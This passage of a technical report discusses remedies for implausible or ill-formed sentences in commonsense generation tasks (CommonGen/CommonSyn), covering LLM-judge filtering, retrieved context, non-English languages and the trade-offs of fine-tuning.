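| Probabilities of all next words | Absurd scenes | Steer word choice with a plausibility score, as BOOST does | Human ratings of models up to 2023; an inference for current ones |
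| Weights | Wordy or incomplete sentences | Fine-tune on full synthetic sentences instead of captions | Experiments with 11 open models and an LLM judge |

Someone with access to the model's weights can also use all the remedies that need less access. It is reasonable to try those first because they require fewer resources and don't change the model's other abilities. This order is an inference, since none of these studies compares all the remedies on one current model.

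Rejecting bad sentences is attractive because after a false alarm the model only has to try again. Suppose 5% of a model's sentences are nonsense, and the judge catches 74% of these and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. Of 1,000 sentences, 13 bad ones and 931 good ones get through, so the share of nonsense falls from 5% to about 1.4%. The real benefit could be smaller if the judge tends to miss the kinds of errors the model makes, so a person should still read some of the accepted sentences.

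Raw web results shouldn't be added to prompts by default, given GPT-4's lower scores. When the errors suggest missing knowledge, a matching sentence is worth adding only if it clearly beats both no added text and an irrelevant sentence on a few test sets.

There is less evidence for languages other than English, and CommonSyn is entirely in English. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues found that context tended to help more in Valencian and Dutch than in English and Spanish, so providing context is worth trying in the first two, with native speakers as raters. Another option is to write the sentence in English and translate it, but this suggestion is inferred from the models' better results in English. Translation can also lose a required word. When the team translated its benchmark, some translated keywords were missing from the translated sentences, and the team had to correct the mismatches.

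Fine-tuning makes most sense for small open models that a user will run many times. CommonGen training has made models worse at other tasks, which is a good reason to test the model on other tasks before and after fine-tuning. If the user needs only one sentence per concept set, the training sentences don't have to vary in wording, but the training sets should have about as many concepts as the real inputs. A higher win+tie rate isn't enough to justify keeping the fine-tuned model, because it may only mean that the sentences got shorter. People should also find fewer nonsensical sentences in its outputs than in the original model's outputs when the original is prompted with a length limit.
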